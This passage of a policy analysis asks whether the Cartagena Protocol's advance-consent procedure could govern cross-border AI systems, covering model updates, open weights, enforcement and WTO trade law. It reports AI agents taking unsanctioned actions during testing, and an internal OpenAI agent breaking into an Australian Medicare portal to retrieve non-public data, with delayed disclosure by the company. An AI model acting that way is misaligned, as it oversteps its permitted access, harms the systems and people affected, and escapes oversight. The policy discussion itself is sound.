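If B never answers, the drafters can let the service launch after the deadline, keep it out, or allow a small trial. Launching by default would favour companies and penalise the governments with the fewest staff. Keeping the service out follows the Protocol more closely, but the new treaty should also expressly require A to stop the company from launching until B consents, which the Protocol does not do.

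This has a drawback for B as well, whose businesses might wait years for a useful product because an office has one overworked official. B could shorten the wait by declaring in advance that it will adopt the decisions of a neighbour or a regional body unless B objects. Its consent would then rest on a declaration it made openly and could withdraw.

#### New versions

The Protocol's exemption for later shipments would not suit the bookkeeping agent, which may change every few weeks. A single approval would soon cover a product that B had never examined, but requiring a new notification for each update would overwhelm B.

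A middle course would require a new notification only for a material change, such as a different underlying model, access to a new kind of account or the removal of a safeguard. Llerena notes that a released model can gain abilities from further training, better prompts, outside tools or a place in a larger program, so the test for a material change must cover more than the model. The company would initially classify its own updates and would be tempted to call them minor. To discourage this, the treaty could require a log of every update, let B inspect it and make approvals expire after a fixed time. B should also be able to reopen its decision when new evidence of harm appears.

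#### Shared registry

A registry modeled on the Biosafety Clearing-House would hold notifications, public summaries, decisions with reasons, and incident reports, so other governments could learn from B's assessment. The drafters must decide who may read each kind of record, because a detailed account of how someone tricked the agent into emptying a bank account could help others do the same. Governments might see such reports immediately, and the public after the flaw is fixed.

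The registry should also record when each notification arrived and when the government answered, so that reviewers could count missed deadlines, which the Cartagena reviews do not do.

#### Enforcement

If the company opens the service without consent, B can fine any local branch, stop payments to the company, have internet providers block the service, or order the company to close the accounts. A company that wants to stay on good terms with a government may obey such an order. In March 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. A company with no staff or assets in B has less reason to obey, so enforcing the treaty would require A to act too. If the company rents its computers, A could trace it through the cloud provider. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that governments make cloud providers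 verify their customers' identities and report to the authorities.

Finally, the drafters would have to decide how to treat sellers in countries outside the treaty. They could copy the Cartagena Protocol's permissive rule, which would leave B to enforce its own law alone, or the Basel Convention's near-ban on trade with non-members. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose resemble the Basel rule. Such bans would put far more pressure on a major AI exporter to join, but B's businesses would lose access to that exporter's products until it did.

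## Where does the comparison between organisms and AI systems hold, and where does it fail?

The bookkeeping agent was an easy case for a consent procedure because it came from a known company, had a launch date and served paying customers in one country. Many AI systems fit worse, but the comparison can still be useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and concluded that a precedent can supply concepts and cautionary lessons even where the technologies differ a great deal. When comparing AI systems with modified organisms, it helps to ask which step of AIA each difference would break.

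### Where AI resembles modified crops

Governments face a product whose dangers experts dispute, as they did with modified crops in the 1990s, but some of the danger from AI is already on record. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts in July 2026 of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Even if Article 10(6) of the Protocol is read narrowly, as requiring evidence that a harm exists, it would let a state be cautious about such agents. That reading would be less help to a state worried about human extinction, a risk argued mostly from theory.

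The geography is similar too. A few countries dominated modified crops in the 1990s, and companies in the United States and China build most of today's leading AI models. The *Mapping* study covers jurisdictions without a leading developer of their own, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Each has to govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax".

These governments have trouble judging foreign AI, but their problem differs somewhat from the one seed importers had. The Protocol gave its poorer members a right to refuse imports before they had the laboratories to exercise that right. For AI the order is roughly reversed. Governments are setting up bodies to test models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on what it finds. Only 22% of the provisions in the study are legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation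 duty on model developers. A consent procedure would add a decision based on the test results.

Releases can also be hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them indefinitely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model and that licence terms do little to control it. Meta's licence forbade military use, for example, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes. Unlike modified plants, which spread without human help, a model needs somebody to run it. But its copies are exact, cost almost nothing and don't depend on the climate. The likeness holds only for open-weight models, because a provider can switch off a hosted model, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023.

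### What crosses the border

Advance informed agreement (AIA) requires a point at which somebody can hold the product back. A sack of seed has several, because an exporter packs it, a carrier ships it and a customs officer can open it. AI reaches a country in at least three ways, which differ considerably in the opportunities they offer to hold it back.

When a model is hosted abroad, only questions and answers cross the border. The receiving state can still penalise the company or block the service. Some users will get around a block by disguising their location, but a consent procedure doesn't have to stop every individual. A bank or a hospital is unlikely to run its accounts on a service that its own government has refused.

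Downloaded weights are much harder to control. Export controls, under which a government licenses sensitive goods and know-how before they leave the country, already face this problem. In a backgrounder for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kolja Brockmann explains that transfers of models are almost always intangible and therefore much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods. To prove a violation, officials must rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Control lists also generally exempt software in the public domain, which could include many open-weight models.

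Brockmann is writing about the exporting government, which can at least audit a company on its own soil, while the importing government can't. There is also no transaction with country B for its government to approve, because the developer publishes the weights once, for everybody. A treaty could still require B's consent before publication. But if one refusal could stop the release, B would be deciding for the whole world, and exporters would never agree to that. If the developer could publish anyway and only had to block downloads from B, somebody would soon post a copy elsewhere.

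Once a model's weights are public, a country could still forbid its own companies to build products on the model, but that is ordinary domestic regulation. Effective control lies with the developer and its government before release. Özcan and colleagues also place control at that stage, proposing tiers of openness in which a model is released more widely only after its developer has shown that the risks are manageable.

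The third case is an agent that acts in B from abroad. Nobody in B has bought or downloaded it, and it arrives as ordinary traffic to a website. Only the website's own security can stop it. AIA can't apply here because there is no import to give notice of.

### Nine months is several versions

The Protocol gives an importing state up to 270 days to decide, and AI developers can release several versions in that time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. If a government had been notified that day (day 0) and used the full period, it would have ruled on R1 on 17 October. By then DeepSeek had made three newer releases: a major update to R1 (28 May, day 128), a successor called V3.1 (21 August, day 213) and an experimental V3.2 (29 September, day 252). Özcan and colleagues describe the May update as bringing R1 back within close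 range of the best closed models.

Defenders of a consent procedure can partly answer this by pointing out that the 270 days are a maximum and that software tests don't have to wait for a growing season. B's businesses could also keep using the last approved version during the review. But that version may contain a flaw that the new one fixes, which would make waiting hazardous, so security fixes would need an exemption.

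B could also approve a model family, along with the developer's methods for testing it, and accept later members of the family on notice alone. But the developer decides what counts as a family. For example, V3.1 replaced R1 in DeepSeek's products even though its name came from a different line of models.

Alternatively, B could require fresh consent only when a model crosses a capability threshold, for instance when it can break into a company network unaided. This seems the better rule, because it ties consent to the hazard and would exempt most updates. The rule depends on tests that detect the capability, and the developer usually runs them first. Lawmakers have so far preferred thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as in the EU and in California, which sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶. That number is easier to check, but it measures how much computation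 went into training and only roughly indicates what the model can do.

Refusals also work only for a short time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Özcan and colleagues say the gap has since narrowed. If B refuses a hosted model because of what it can do, people in B may be able to download a model with similar capabilities within a year or so. The delay could still be useful if B uses it to repair the systems most at risk.

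### A product that changes after approval

An approval under AIA assumes that later shipments will contain the same organism, but customers can change an AI model after they receive it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, can remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard evaluations often missed. After B approves an open-weight model, its companies may end up running hundreds of variants that no official has examined. AIA would not apply to those variants because they never crossed a border.

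Crop regulators face a milder form of this problem when breeders cross two approved genetically modified plants. The EU assesses the offspring as a new product, while the United States mostly does not, and neither approach has made the system unworkable. But a company can fine-tune a model in an afternoon, much faster than breeders can develop a new plant, which takes years.

For updates by the original seller, the reconstructed procedure required a new notification only if the changes were material. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) cites a similar limit in the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. When a product changes after a government has checked it, the new check must cover only what is necessary to establish that the product still meets the rules. Demanding a full new dossier with every update would be hard to reconcile with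 that limit. But if ordinary tests miss a weakened safeguard, officials can't easily tell in advance how much checking is necessary.

### Harm from a system that nobody imported

A 2026 incident in Australia illustrates how little a refusal can protect against. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

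OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

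The breach would still have happened if Australia had refused every product OpenAI sells. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology OpenAI published on 28 September, says the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation". No launch had taken place in Australia or anywhere else. Modified organisms can also enter a country that has refused them, for example through pollen that crosses the border. But pollen mostly threatens neighbouring countries, while an agent can reach any computer on the internet.

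The Protocol's duty to warn other states about unintentional crossings, in Article 17, fits this case much better than its consent procedure does. That duty does not depend on an import. It would need some changes, which the Australian dates help to identify:

- Article 17 binds a government once that government knows of a release. Here the company knew first, so the duty to report would have to start with the company and run from its own discovery.
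- OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second period. The first calls for a duty to monitor agents while they run.
- The warning has to reach somebody who will read it, so the contact point that the Protocol already expects of each Party would need staff to watch it.
- Article 17 applies only where significant harm is likely. If OpenAI's account is right, this breach might have fallen below that line, yet Australia plainly needed to know that its portal had a hole in it.

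Existing AI laws share the last weakness. The *Mapping* study cites a comparison that found no duty to report near misses in California's or the EU's reporting rules, and it finds the same gap among the middle powers.

Australia's response has concentrated on reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation from the official review that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all eighteen recommendations. It also plans a regulator, and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside evaluations and report incidents to officials. But Australia can't easily inspect training runs in California,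 which limits what a national law of this kind can do. A treaty would have the same limit if the exporting states declined to join, as most of the big crop exporters did with the Protocol.

Refusal might protect a country indirectly if it pushed developers to make their models safer for everyone. Commentators cited in the *Mapping* study disagree about whether market rules have this effect. One argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and other customers very little. Another replies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes safeguards in the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code apply it worldwide. Even if the second view is right, large markets have the leverage. Such pressure also would not have helped in the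 Medicare case, because OpenAI was running that agent without the safeguards of its public products.

Requiring B's consent is still useful against more ordinary harms. The bookkeeping agent could lose money for thousands of small businesses in B, and B could prevent that by keeping the agent out until the tests improve.

### What trade law would make of a refusal

If a country refuses to admit a foreign company's AI system, the exporting country could complain to the WTO. No WTO panel seems to have ruled on such a refusal yet, so the outcome is partly guesswork. Much would depend on whether the system counts as a good or a service. Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, says that AI can be either. A robot is a good, while a hosted assistant is most naturally a service and falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The law is unsettled where the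 same function comes in both forms, as with car navigation, which drivers can buy as an app or as a separate device.

The exporter of a hosted model would probably first invoke Article XVI of GATS. Under that article, a country that has promised to open a service sector may not limit the number of suppliers unless it reserved the right to do so. In a 2005 case about American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's appeal judges treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, and an exporter could make the same argument against a refusal under AIA. Article VI requires that licensing procedures and technical standards not burden trade more than necessary. A long wait for a decision might breach that requirement even if the country eventually approved the model.

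The refusing state would then invoke the exceptions in Article XIV, which cover public morals, public order, health, privacy, safety and the prevention of fraud. Sekine thinks the EU's AI Act could qualify under them, and that the necessity requirement would be the hardest to meet. To judge necessity, a panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade, then considers whether a milder measure was reasonably available. For the bookkeeping agent, an obvious milder measure is to require human confirmation of large payments. B would have to explain why that wasn't enough, so conditional approval is legally safer than refusal.

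Uncertainty makes B's position worse because GATS has no clause permitting provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. The WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which governed *EC–Biotech*, does have one. The GATS exception for national security won't often help B, because it generally requires a war or "other emergency in international relations", although one recent panel read those words more loosely than an earlier one had.

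AI inside physical products comes under the agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires governments to notify one another of draft rules and lets them object. China objected to the EU's AI Act in March 2022, complaining that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that inspectors could demand source code. The EU replied that inspectors would have to give reasons and show that they needed the code to check a high-risk system. B could expect the same complaint about its dossier. Da Fonseca Azevedo notes that a technical regulation in line with international standards is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily. The presumption doesn't cover procedures for checking individual products, and a consent procedure would probably count as one of those.

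An AI treaty could state that refusals under it are lawful. This would help only between its members, and after *EC–Biotech* it might not help reliably even between them.

### The warning from the crop dispute

Andrew Grotto, in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, treats the history of genetically modified crops as a "precautionary tale" for AI. Readers could easily mistake his description of the crops for one of AI. He writes that mainly American companies brought the technology to market with great promises, and that most scientists and policy elites thought it safe while some commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe. Science fiction, he adds, had long given the public images of disaster.

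Critics of Europe's crop policy think it had bad results. ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from an American think tank that campaigns for innovation, reports that permits for field trials became almost impossible to obtain in Europe, academic laboratories stopped this research, and the industry moved most of its work to the Americas. The EU also promoted its approach abroad, and many developing countries copied it. In 2013, the United States had over 70 million hectares of modified crops, while the EU had less than 0.1 million (Kenneally and O'Farrell, 2025).

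These figures measure how far the two policies diverged, but don't show which was wiser. They also overstate what Europe gave up, because it kept importing modified crops and for years bought more of them than anyone else. A country that refuses a hosted model has no equally good substitute. It can buy goods and services that foreign firms produce with AI, but its own firms would have to compete with those firms without the tool. On this point, the warning applies more strongly to AI than it did to crops.

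The precautionary reply is that refusing a safe system is a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one. A country that refuses a safe system loses some years of benefit but can reverse its decision, while nobody can undo a dangerous release. Druzin and colleagues make the legal version of this argument, citing a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The reply is persuasive for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and much less so for software that files tax returns. It also creates a difficulty for advance informed agreement, because precaution makes most sense against catastrophes, and refusing a product would not protect a country from a catastrophe that began in another.
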